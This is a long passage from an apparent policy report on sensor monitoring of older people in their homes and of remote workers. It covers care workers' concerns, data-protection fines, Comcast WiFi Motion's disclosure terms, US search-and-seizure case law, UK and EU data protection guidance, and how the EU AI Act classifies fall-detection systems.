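A worker named Gillian described making a cheese sandwich for a client with motor neurone disease. A bit of cheese always fell off when she cut it. She wanted to eat the piece but wondered whether someone watching would accuse her of stealing. Nobody had told her what the family would consider acceptable.

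None of Hayes's interviewees suggested that cameras might protect them against false accusations.

Some aides in the Stanford workshops hoped for that kind of protection, perhaps because the researchers had asked them to think of benefits as well as harms.

Families have real cases of abuse and theft in mind. Hayes reports that 36 per cent of English safeguarding referrals in 2012/13 alleged abuse by care workers, and that about a quarter of those cases involved home care workers. Home care workers were therefore accused in about 9 per cent of all referrals, though a referral does not establish that abuse occurred. They were most often accused of financial abuse, which radar and motion sensors would be poor at detecting because they can show that a worker went into the bedroom but not whether she took money.

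Hayes also notes that employers have a legal duty to show that monitoring is justified and proportionate, but that this duty did not seem to apply to relatives who filmed a worker they didn't employ. An agency could therefore benefit from footage that it might not have been allowed to record itself.

### People who work from their own homes

An employer who checks where remote staff are may learn about their private lives, because they work in their own homes. Italy's data protection authority fined ARSAC, an agricultural agency in the region of Calabria, €50,000 in a case about such checks (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 13 marzo 2025*, 2025).

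About 100 of ARSAC's 540 employees worked remotely. They clocked in and out with an app called Time Relax, which sent their coordinates each time. ARSAC compared the coordinates with the places named in each person's remote-working agreement. It also made random checks, in which an inspector phoned employees, told them to clock out and in again, and asked them to email their exact location.

One woman clocked out at 9:29 and in at 9:30. The app showed her 40 to 50 kilometres from the nearest agreed location. ARSAC began disciplinary proceedings against her but later suspended them. She complained to the authority.

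ARSAC argued that the unions had agreed to the system and that it served organisational needs and safety at work. The authority rejected this. Italian law lets employers use technology that can monitor staff if it serves a purpose such as organisation, safety or protecting property, and if any monitoring of their work is incidental. ARSAC had used the app to check directly whether employees were obeying their agreements, which a deal with the unions could not make lawful.

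The authority also found the tracking unnecessary. Under Italian law, this kind of remote work has no precise constraints on time or place, and managers can check the work through reports and results. Recording where the woman was temporarily staying intruded on her private life. ARSAC had not properly informed staff or assessed the risks beforehand. Because it had collected the data unlawfully, it could not use them to discipline her.

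### Why an employee's consent is rarely free

ARSAC also pointed out that the app asked for permission before reading anyone's location. The authority replied that employees' consent is not a valid basis for this kind of tracking, whether the employer is public or private.

Consent has to be freely given, but an employer controls an employee's pay, duties and perhaps chances of promotion, so the employee can seldom be sure that refusing is safe, even if nobody threatens her. ARSAC itself said that an employee who did not give the app permission could not clock in remotely.

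An employee's consent could be freely given if refusing had no negative consequences for her. For example, a care agency might offer an optional alarm that sends a worker's location only when she presses it, and not tell her manager who has declined. If the agency needs location data to pay her, asking for her consent is misleading, because she has no real choice. The agency should find another legal basis or collect less data.

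In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. The company's software recorded when remote staff had not touched the keyboard or mouse for between 3 and 15 minutes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The software tracked activity rather than location, but an employee who was reading a contract or talking to a client on the phone would look idle, just as a motion detector can miss someone reading in an armchair.

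A home care agency may still be able to record where a visit takes place despite the Italian decision, because a care worker has to be at a particular address at a particular time, whereas ARSAC's staff had a legal right to some flexibility. But the agency would need a purpose other than watching her, and neither her signature nor a notice would be enough. Liguori (2026) finds that many Italian companies that track their vehicles wrongly think a GPS unit and a privacy notice are all they need.

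## What may the companies that run the sensors, and the police, do with the record?

Many home sensors send their data to a company, so the police or another business can ask that company for a location record without going to the home. WiFi Motion, from the American internet provider Comcast, is a good example because its terms are public and it could reach far more homes than most care products.

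### What WiFi Motion detects

WiFi Motion detects movement between a Comcast router and up to three Wi-Fi devices that stay in one place, such as a television or a printer. Comcast tells customers to imagine an oval connecting the router to each device. The app can send an alert when there is movement, shows which device sensed it, and lists events from the past seven days, but it doesn't give an exact position. A daughter who selected the television in her mother's bedroom and a printer in the hall would get a rough idea of where her mother was.

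On the highest setting, the system may detect the wave of a hand. Comcast suggests lower settings for people who share walls with neighbours, presumably because the system could otherwise detect the neighbours' movements. Another setting filters out pets up to about 40 pounds, but it can also filter out small children.

Comcast introduced WiFi Motion in 2025. In August 2026 it made the feature part of Xfinity Shield, a package it advertises for "tens of millions of homes and devices" (Comcast, 2026). That figure describes the whole package. WiFi Motion is off by default, and Comcast does not appear to have published how many customers use it, so The Next Web's headline, *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors*, goes too far.

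Comcast says that WiFi Motion does not identify individuals or track their precise movements, and that it does not monitor the motion or the alerts. Nothing suggests that this is untrue, although researchers have identified people from other Wi-Fi data. But Comcast knows the customer's name and address, so if she lives alone, it can link the record to her even though the software does not recognise her.

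### What Comcast's terms allow

On its support page, Comcast reserves the right to share the results. "Subject to applicable law", the company "may disclose information generated by your WiFi Motion to third parties without further notice" in three situations:

- in connection with a police investigation or legal proceeding
- in any dispute to which Comcast is a party
- in response to a court order or a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that often needs no judge's approval.

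The page carried this wording in July 2025. Gizmodo's *Millions of Comcast WiFi Routers Can Now Tell When You’re Moving* quoted the same clause in August 2026 but left out "Subject to applicable law". Those words mean the clause can't override a law that requires a warrant.

Because the clause lists investigations separately from court orders and subpoenas, it could cover giving records to officers who simply ask. Comcast's stated practice is stricter. In Comcast's *Guidance for Law Enforcement* (2026), updated in July, the company says it will not release subscriber information without a valid legal request, except in an emergency. What it requires depends on the data and the situation:

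| Data or situation | What Comcast requires |
|---|---|
| Name, address, times of internet sessions | Subpoena |
| Email, photographs, home security video | Warrant |
| Danger of death or serious injury | Officer's signed statement describing the emergency, then legal paperwork afterwards |
| Civil case, such as a divorce | Judge's order that gives the subscriber notice and a chance to object |
| Subscriber agrees | Proof of consent |
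| WiFi Motion history | Not specified |

It would be sensible to require police to get a warrant for a history of movement in someone's living room, because such a record is more like security video than a billing address.

The rule on consent could work badly for a monitored person who is not the subscriber. If a daughter pays for her mother's internet, the daughter is the subscriber, and she could agree to give the police a record of her mother's movements. Comcast generally tries to tell customers about government requests if they ask, but the mother might not be told because she is not the customer.

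Comcast's *Transparency Report* counts 17,959 criminal demands in the first half of 2025. Nearly three-quarters were subpoenas, and 2,406 were warrants. Comcast also received 3,688 emergency requests, about 20 a day. Some emergency requests could help an older person, for example if she isn't answering her door and the police want to know whether anyone has moved inside. The figures cover all of Comcast's services, so they don't show whether anyone asked for WiFi Motion data.

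### Police use of similar records

There seems to be no public case of police obtaining WiFi Motion records, but police have used other data from inside homes. Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union warned in MIT Technology Review's *How Wi-Fi sensing became usable tech* (2024) that police could use Wi-Fi sensing data to harass people.

In Arkansas, detectives investigating a death in 2015 obtained smart water meter records showing that James Bates's home had used 140 gallons between 1 and 3 a.m. Police took this as a sign that he had washed away evidence, although the meter could not show why the water was used. Prosecutors charged him with murder but dropped the case in 2017.

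For years, police in Sacramento, California, asked the public power utility to search its customer records for homes with suspiciously high electricity use, hoping to find cannabis growers. The utility gave them more than 33,000 tips. In November 2025 a state court ruled that the programme violated California's privacy law for utility customers. Medical equipment can also use a lot of electricity, so a programme like this could send police to the home of someone who is ill.

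Companies have also given police home recordings without a warrant. In July 2022 Amazon told a US senator that its doorbell-camera company, Ring, had done so 11 times that year without the owner's consent, in cases Ring considered emergencies.

### Would the police need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police normally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime will be found there. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. Both rules could apply to a sensor record, because it describes the inside of a home but is held by a company.

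In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal agents had carried out a search simply by pointing a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon from a car. The imager showed that part of the house was unusually hot, which helped the agents get a warrant, and they found more than 100 cannabis plants inside. The ruling covers technology "not in general public use" that reveals details of a home which police could previously have learned only by going in.

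That wording could become a problem as Wi-Fi sensing spreads, because a prosecutor might argue that a feature available to millions of households is in general public use. The better answer is that customers use the feature in their own homes, and hardly anyone uses it to look into someone else's.

Police have also used radar to detect people through walls. In *United States v. Denson* (2014), officers in Kansas had used a handheld radar before entering a man's home to arrest him. A federal appeals court said the device raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions" but didn't answer them, because the officers had other reasons to believe he was inside.

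In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered meters that the city's own utility had installed to record electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the data was a search, because the readings could reveal what people were doing at home and residents had not truly chosen to share them. But it found the search reasonable, since the city wanted to modernise its grid rather than prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were more frequent or the police could get them more easily.

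*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) weakened the old rule about information held by companies. The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, partly because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. The majority called the decision narrow. It said that obtaining seven days of these records is a search, but did not rule on shorter periods.

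The closest ruling to the WiFi Motion question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery in Virginia, police used a warrant to get Google's data on phones within 150 metres of the scene. Google eventually named three users, including Okello Chatrie, who had opted in to a feature that recorded his phone's location about every two minutes. An appeals court panel had held that he couldn't expect privacy for two hours of data he had voluntarily shared.

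The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Even if they find it invalid, Chatrie may not benefit. The trial court had already found the warrant unlawful but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

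None of these cases involved a record of movements inside a home that a resident had agreed to create:

| Case | Who gathered the data | About the inside of a home? | Did the person choose to create the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kyllo* | Police | Yes | No |
| *Naperville* | City utility | Yes | No |
| *Carpenter* | Phone companies | Not specifically | Only by using a phone |
| *Chatrie* | Google | Not specifically | Yes |
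| A WiFi Motion record | Comcast | Yes | The account holder did, but others in the home may not have |

A prosecutor could argue that *Chatrie* does not apply to home sensors. The holding, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns "records about his cell phone's location". A phone is close to a necessity, but WiFi Motion is an optional extra whose records do not track a named person.

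The argument for requiring a warrant is stronger. It would be odd if the police needed a warrant to learn which street someone walked down but not to learn when she got out of bed. *Chatrie* also makes it hard to argue that people lose protection just by opting in. An older woman whose alternative is a care home may have no more choice about sensors than other people have about phones.

Even a clear ruling for residents might not protect everyone the sensors record. US courts generally let an overnight guest challenge a search of the host's home, but not someone who came briefly on business. A care worker might therefore be unable to object if prosecutors used data from her client's sensors against her. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it would not stop a company from using the record in a lawsuit or selling it to an insurer. Privacy statutes might.

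### Advertising, training and insurance

Comcast also sells advertising, and a record of movement in the living room could help show whether anyone was there to see an advert. According to ConductAtlas, a website that uses software to summarise companies' terms, Comcast's privacy policy of April 2026 allows personalised advertising and states no limit on selling data that are aggregated or have had identifying details removed. No person checked that summary, and it describes the company's general policy. There seems to be no public evidence that Comcast sells WiFi Motion data or uses them for advertising.

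Companies have used other home data in ways customers did not expect. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting employees watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train its software without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete certain videos and software developed from them.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent. Insurers bought some of the data and used it to set prices or refuse cover.

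A home insurer might also want to know how often a house stands empty, and a company selling long-term care insurance might want to know how often a customer gets up at night. There seems to be no documented case of an insurer buying a location record from a home-care system. If one did, a customer might pay more because the software had counted a visitor's trips to the bathroom as hers.

### When the company changes hands or shuts down

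Comcast's *Xfinity Residential Services Agreement* (2026) lets the company transfer the contract to another business without notifying the customer. Comcast can also change its services with or without notice, as far as the law allows, and customers who keep using a service for more than 30 days accept the change. Comcast describes WiFi Motion as opt-in, but a TechRadar writer cited by The Next Web worried that a future update could turn it on by default, which the contract might permit. Customers also agree to settle most disputes through individual arbitration unless they opt out early, so a court might never decide whether such a change was lawful.

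Sensing companies sometimes change owners. The security company ADT has bought Origin, whose researchers built the Wi-Fi dataset CSI-Bench. iRobot, whose vacuum cleaners map customers' homes, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan for its main Chinese manufacturer to take it over. A customer who trusted the original company may know nothing about the new owner.

Other services have shut down. Linksys dropped its Wi-Fi sensing, and in June 2024 Amazon closed Alexa Together, a subscription that let families check on older relatives. The smart-home company Insteon switched off its servers in April 2022 without warning its customers.

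The records may outlast the service. Comcast reserves the right to delete a customer's data when her contract ends, but that clause does not require it to. If Comcast does delete the data, the customer could lose a record she wanted to keep, such as several years of sleep data that her doctor had been using.

Before buying sensors, a council or family should ask the company to promise several months' notice of any closure, a copy of the record in a usable format and written confirmation that it has deleted its own copy. They should also test whether the device can still call for help without the company's servers. If it can't, the person being monitored needs a backup, such as a pendant alarm from a different supplier.

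## What do data protection and AI laws require, and who checks?

The law already requires some of what sensor companies promise, so buyers don't have to rely on those promises alone. How much it requires depends on who bought the sensor, what the software works out from the signals, and which country the home is in.

Ake-Kob, Aleksic and colleagues describe a good test case in *Position paper on ethical, legal and social challenges*, written for GoodBrother, a European research network on care systems that use cameras and microphones. Anna, a fictional 77-year-old widow, lives alone in a Polish city and tends to fall in her bathroom at night. Her son Piotr wants to give her a camera that sends him and her healthcare provider an alarm with a picture if she falls. Anna worries that someone will see her naked and that her friends will stop visiting.

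Suppose Piotr buys a ceiling radar instead. It sends fall alarms to his phone and sends the maker's servers a minute-by-minute record of which room she is in.

### Who is responsible for Anna's record?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in Poland. Britain kept a very similar version after leaving the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published detailed guidance on connected devices in the home. The EU has no equivalent guidance, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

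A company can be a controller whatever the wording of its contract. The ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* lists the decisions that count towards being a controller, such as what to collect, about whom, and how long to keep it. The radar company makes all of those decisions about Anna, so it is a controller.

If a council bought the radar, the company might be only a processor, like the supplier of Lilli in Camden. But a company can be both a controller and a processor. The ICO gives the example of a software supplier that works for a device maker but also uses the data to improve its own product. The supplier needs its own legal ground for that second use, and so would a radar company that trained its fall detector on a council's records.

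Piotr, by contrast, can almost certainly look at his mother's movements on the app without any duties under the GDPR, because it does not cover what someone does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The ICO's draft *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2025) gives the example of visitors using a smart speaker, where the owner's handling of their data is a household activity but the manufacturer's is not.

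In the position paper, Anna asks whether she needs her friends' consent. The GDPR doesn't require it if she uses the system purely for herself, although the company still needs a legal ground for any data about them.

The exemption has limits. The ICO says that a driver who posts dashcam footage online has gone beyond personal use, and Piotr presumably would too if he posted a chart of his mother's activity at night. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Czech man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed a public footpath. A sensor that detected people in the flat next door could raise the same problem.

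Anna therefore has hardly any data protection rights against her son, but she has several against the company. She can ask for a copy of her record, have mistakes corrected, and in some cases object to its use or have it deleted. But the account is in Piotr's name, and the ICO acknowledges that people without an account may find it difficult to get information or exercise their rights. The company could make this easier by printing a code on the radar that lets the person living with it make a request directly.

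### Which legal grounds exist besides consent?

The GDPR gives six grounds for using personal data. Several of them work badly when a relative is the customer.

| Ground | Could it cover a radar in Anna's flat? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if Anna agrees freely. A box that Piotr ticks in the app is not her consent |
| Contract | Only if Anna is a party to it. A contract with Piotr is not a ground for using her data |
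| Legal obligation | Rarely, because a law would have to require the company to use the data |
| Vital interests | In an emergency, such as telling an ambulance crew which room she is in |
| Public task | For a council or health service whose legal functions include arranging her care |
| Legitimate interests | Possibly, if the monitoring is necessary and its benefits outweigh the intrusion. Anna can object |

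Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since added another ground. It lets a controller use data where this is necessary to safeguard a vulnerable person, including an adult at risk, without the balancing exercise that legitimate interests normally require. This ground might cover monitoring a woman who can't protect herself from neglect, but it would be a poor fit for a healthy 77-year-old whose son worries about her. Even for someone at risk, the company would have to show that it needed every minute of the record.

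Under separate British rules on electronic communications, a company needs the user's consent to store information on an internet-connected radar or read information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for the service the user asked for. Sending a fall alarm should pass that test. Collecting data for advertising would not, and the ICO's draft says that needing the income does not make advertising necessary.

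These rules also set strict limits on "location data", meaning information that a communications network or service collects about where a device is. The ICO says the limits don't apply to GPS positions or connections to nearby Wi-Fi equipment, because these arise independently of the communications provider. For the same reason, the limits presumably don't apply to a radar's room estimate, as in Anna's case.

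### When does location become health data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to health data but not to location data. The ICO uses step counts to show what qualifies as health data. A step count alone is unlikely to qualify, because a low count may only mean that someone left her fitness tracker in a drawer. It probably does qualify if an insurer uses it to predict her health and set her premium. According to Lewis Silkin, the final guidance applies the same reasoning to a count that a company turns into a wellness score.

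By this logic, "in the bathroom at 3:20" is probably ordinary personal data, while "five bathroom visits, possible infection" is health data. A fall alarm is harder to classify, but a company whose product is meant to detect whether Anna has been hurt would be wise to treat it as health data.

The British approach depends heavily on whether the company intends to infer something sensitive. That leaves a gap, because Piotr can infer things about Anna's bladder from the raw chart himself. EU law may go further. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner could count as sensitive data, because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. A record showing that the same friend stays in Anna's bedroom every Saturday might count too.

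Data about someone's body also gets the extra protection when it is used to recognise her. The ICO gives the example of a speaker that recognises its users' voices. Even a guest who never registered her voice makes a query that is treated as sensitive, because the speaker has to compare her voice with the stored ones. A radar that could distinguish Anna's walk from her carer's would have to check every visitor's walk in the same way.

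A company that uses health data needs an ordinary legal ground and must also meet one of a list of special conditions. The law firm Browne Jacobson says that for most connected products this condition will be the user's explicit consent. Another condition covers health or social care provided by people with a duty of confidentiality, so a council or clinic would have more options than a gadget company.

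### When must someone assess the risks beforehand?

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk". Large-scale use of health data always requires one, as does extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. The ICO says most uses of data from connected home products are likely to be high-risk, because they involve households, health, habits and relationships. The radar company should therefore have completed an assessment before it sold Piotr anything, but Piotr doesn't need to complete one himself.

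Controllers write these assessments themselves and have to consult the regulator only if they can't reduce a high risk. They don't normally have to publish the result. Most customers have no such document to read, but Camden council's assessment of Lilli is public, so outsiders can see that it names two different legal grounds for using the data.

### What does the UK guidance ask for?

On 11 June 2026 the ICO published the final version of its guidance. ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) summarises it, and its main points translate fairly easily to Anna's radar:

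- Protective settings should be on by default, and the product should collect only what it strictly needs. A fall radar could arrive with the alarm switched on and the room history switched off.
- Consent needs a clear opt-in, and withdrawing it must be just as easy. If Anna can agree by pressing a button, she shouldn't have to ring a helpline to stop.
- The company should explain how it uses data in plain language and at relevant moments. Anna has an old mobile phone without apps, so a notice in Piotr's app would never reach her.
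- Security has to last for the product's lifetime, with updates, encryption and multifactor authentication.

The guidance also endorses "positive friction", which means deliberately slowing people down when they make a choice about their data. For example, when Piotr first opens the live map, the app could show a screen with the question "Does your mother know you can see this?" He could dismiss it in five seconds, but it might prompt a conversation.

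The ICO acknowledges that getting consent from several people in a shared home "may be difficult" when some have no account, as quoted by Lewis Silkin. The ICO's main solution is to offer more accounts, which does little for brief visitors.

The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* describes how the final guidance differs from the draft. The guidance now covers phones and tablets when people use them to control a connected product, which includes Piotr's app. Two respondents pointed out that abusers use these products against people they live with. The ICO acknowledged this in the guidance but chose not to discuss specific harms in more detail, which is a pity, because product designers are among its intended readers. Only 13 individuals and organisations responded, four of them universities.

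The guidance does not cover smart meters or products used in enterprise and industrial settings. It covers a radar that Piotr buys online, but not a scheme that monitors Anna's water use through her meter. It is less clear whether it covers a radar that a care home buys for its bedrooms. The GDPR's duties apply in all three cases, even where the guidance's detailed advice does not.

Good advice may not change much on its own. The consumer group Which? (2025) told the ICO that its research had found a "repeated and wholesale absence" of good data protection in connected products. The ICO plans to look next at connected televisions, which are in 70 per cent of British households. That is sensible if the aim is to reach the most people, but it delays scrutiny of care sensors.

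### Is a fall radar high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Makers of "high-risk" systems will have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Piotr will have no such duties, because the act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The maker of his radar will have them only if the radar counts as high-risk.

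The best guide so far to which AI systems count as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what it is used for.

Medical device law is the most likely product route for Anna's radar. If the maker says that the radar detects sleep apnoea, for example, it is probably selling a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that an outside organisation, called a notified body, must check all but the simplest medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a device that needs this check, or a safety component of one.

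A radar that only calls for help after a fall is harder to classify. The maker could argue that an alarm doesn't diagnose or treat anything. Ake-Kob and colleagues ask for explicit guidance on the boundary between health monitoring and medical devices, because it determines which rules a developer has to follow.

A fall radar might also count as a "safety component", which the act defines as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission says that a smart thermostat is not normally a safety component, since a fault would only leave someone uncomfortable or with a bigger bill. A missed fall is much more serious. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment or something equivalent, and makers of radio equipment can generally check its basic safety themselves. An ordinary fall radar is therefore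 probably not high-risk on this ground. This is an inference, because the draft's chapter on products mentions neither fall detection nor home care monitoring.

The other route is a list of high-risk uses. Whether Anna's system is on it depends on features that a software update could add.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shows which room an unnamed person is in | No | It doesn't compare anyone with a stored biometric profile |
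| Recognises Anna and her carer by their walk | Probably | It compares them with stored profiles without their active involvement |
| Uses her walk to sort her into an early or advanced stage of a disease | Yes | The Commission gives almost exactly this example |
| Infers from her heartbeat that she is sad | Yes | It recognises emotions from biometric data |
| Tells Piotr that she may have fallen | Probably not | Piotr, not the software, decides whether to call an ambulance |
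| Decides whether to send an ambulance and how urgently | Yes | It dispatches or prioritises emergency services |
| Helps a public authority decide how much care she can have | Probably | It evaluates her eligibility for essential public services |
| Sets the price of her private long-term care insurance | Yes | It assesses or prices risk for health insurance |

The European Commission gives following someone by her red scarf as an example of simple tracking that doesn't involve biometric data, but it treats a person's gait as biometric data. Software that looks for signs of dementia based on how someone walks would therefore be high-risk, while software that relies on when she opens her pillbox might not be, although both could indicate that she has dementia.

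Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. A maker also can't avoid it by splitting the system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the parts together if they jointly influence a decision about someone.

Since 2 February 2025 the act has banned AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it seriously distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary monitoring of an older person doesn't meet that description, but a service might if it used Anna's sleep record to work out when she was most confused and then pressed her to buy things she couldn't afford.

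### When do these rules start?

Some requirements of the EU's AI Act will apply later than planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
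| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley gives a still later date, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities, which could include care services that buy sensors.

Products already on sale may also avoid the requirements. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model unless it changes the design significantly. Piotr could buy a radar in 2029 that the high-risk rules had never covered. The exemption also gives companies a reason not to change old designs that need improvement.

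The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that part of the draft will need to be reviewed.

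### What if Anna lived in Seattle?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA would normally apply if a hospital supplied Anna's radar and monitored her through it, but not if Piotr bought the same radar in a shop, even if it recorded her breathing all night.

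Some states have tried to fill this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it could apply to signs of illness in a record of bathroom visits. Without consent, a company may collect such data only as needed to provide something the person herself requested. If Piotr ordered the radar, the company would apparently need his mother's consent. It would also need her signed authorisation to sell the data, and she could sue over a violation.

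But the act does not protect people acting in an employment context, so Anna's carer would probably have no claim over data about her own visits. Nevada has a similar law, but people can't sue under it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act nationwide against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly, as it did with Ring. One of its rules also requires many health apps not covered by HIPAA to tell people about a breach, which can include sharing their data without permission. The commission mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and it is less likely to act against a company that honestly discloses intrusive monitoring than against one that breaks a promise of privacy.

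The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, looks mainly at what the maker says the product is for. A low-risk product that encourages healthy habits generally counts as a "general wellness" product, and the FDA doesn't check it before sale. A radar may qualify if its maker says it helps people develop a better sleep routine, but the same radar becomes a medical device if the maker says it detects sleep apnoea. This gives companies a reason to make modest claims in their legal documents while using marketing photographs to suggest that their products do more.

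### Who looks at an installed system?

None of these laws requires an official to visit Anna's flat, and each body that might take an interest sees only part of what happens there.

| Body | What it can examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | The company's records, contracts and security | Piotr's private use of the app |
| Care inspector | How a registered care provider treats people | A radar that a relative bought |
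| Council or insurer that pays | Anything it makes a condition of the contract | Problems it would rather not find, if the sensors save money |
| Notified body | A medical device and its maker's quality system | How a family uses the device after buying it |
| Court | Evidence in the case before it | Anyone who doesn't sue or isn't the subject of proceedings |

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, can audit organisations, take enforcement action and prosecute some offences. Regulators in Italy and France have fined employers for monitoring remote staff. But the Italian case began with a complaint from an employee who knew about the tracking and faced disciplinary proceedings because of it. Anna is much less likely to complain if she has forgotten about the white box on her ceiling, or thinks it would get her son into trouble.

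Care inspectors go into buildings and talk to people, so they can notice things that a complaint-based system misses. England's CQC did so at the two Essex care homes with door alarms and bedroom cameras. But it inspects only providers that must register with it, and a firm that just sells sensors and alerts relatives by phone may not have to.

Councils are in some ways better placed than either. They can refuse to buy a system that keeps too much data, and insist on seeing test results from ordinary homes. They also send staff to review people's care. But a council that has counted on savings from sensors has an incentive to conclude that they work.

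A medical device certificate means that an outside body has checked the device and its maker, but the check doesn't cover whether Anna agreed to the device or whether Piotr uses it decently. Under the AI Act, makers of most systems on the list of high-risk uses will assess their own systems. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems. A label saying that a product complies with the act could therefore be based only on its maker's own assessment.

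Courts can examine one person's situation most closely, but after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, fewer people who are content living at home will come before the Court of Protection.

### What would better checking look like?

Ake-Kob and colleagues recommend codes of conduct that list which data it is reasonable to collect in assisted living, and official advice on how long to keep them. Their recommendations are for systems with cameras and microphones, but would suit radar just as well. The law currently requires "no more than necessary", and each company decides what that means. A published norm, such as seven days for detailed records, would let buyers see that a product keeping them for five years exceeds it.

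They also call for short standard forms and icons, periodic checks of AI systems for bias, and a consent process more flexible than a single yes at the start. For example, they suggest letting people confirm consent with a gesture. That might help someone who struggles with words, but software could easily mistake a wave at a visitor for permission, so a person should check what the gesture meant.

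Independent audits would catch some of the differences between the paperwork and what a monitoring system does in someone's home. An auditor could measure how much data a radar sends, test whether a deleted record is really gone, and check who can log in. She could do this in a random sample of homes rather than all of them. Suppose a council monitors 600 homes, and in 30 of them a former carer or estranged relative still has access. Checking 20 homes chosen at random would give her about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such case, and checking 60 would give her about a 96 per cent chance.

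The audit would also intrude on privacy. To check who has access, the auditor needs the list of accounts and the settings, but not the data recorded about Anna at night. Someone other than the supplier should choose the auditor and the homes to be audited, because a supplier that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

The AI Act will create a public EU database of systems on its list of high-risk uses. Cooley notes that makers who decide that a listed system is exempt because it poses no significant risk must still register it, though by a simpler procedure. The Commission had proposed dropping that duty, but the EU's lawmakers refused. Registration should make it easier to spot companies that have understated their products' risks, but a fall-detection radar that isn't on the high-risk list won't appear in the database.

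A register would be more useful to families if it covered every monitoring product that councils and health services buy, and showed each product's impact assessment, how long it keeps data, its false-alarm rate and any findings by regulators. It should never list the homes where the products are installed, because burglars could use it to find older people who live alone.

In the United States, some state Medicaid programmes pay for remote monitoring of people who get care at home, so they could also protect clients by attaching conditions to the payment. In Berridge's survey of abuse investigators in Washington State, many had been unsure whether someone had agreed to a device, which suggests that the conditions should cover consent. A programme could refuse to pay until a person with no stake in the sale had spoken to the client alone, explained what relatives would see and offered some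 other form of help. It could then pay for the same conversation every six months.

Those visits would cost money that might otherwise go on care, and a client who is frightened of her son may not say so to a stranger in half an hour. They would also not help someone like Anna, whose son paid for the radar himself. She would still need a regulator that examines products without waiting for complaints, or a doctor or care worker who notices the box on the ceiling and asks her what it is for.
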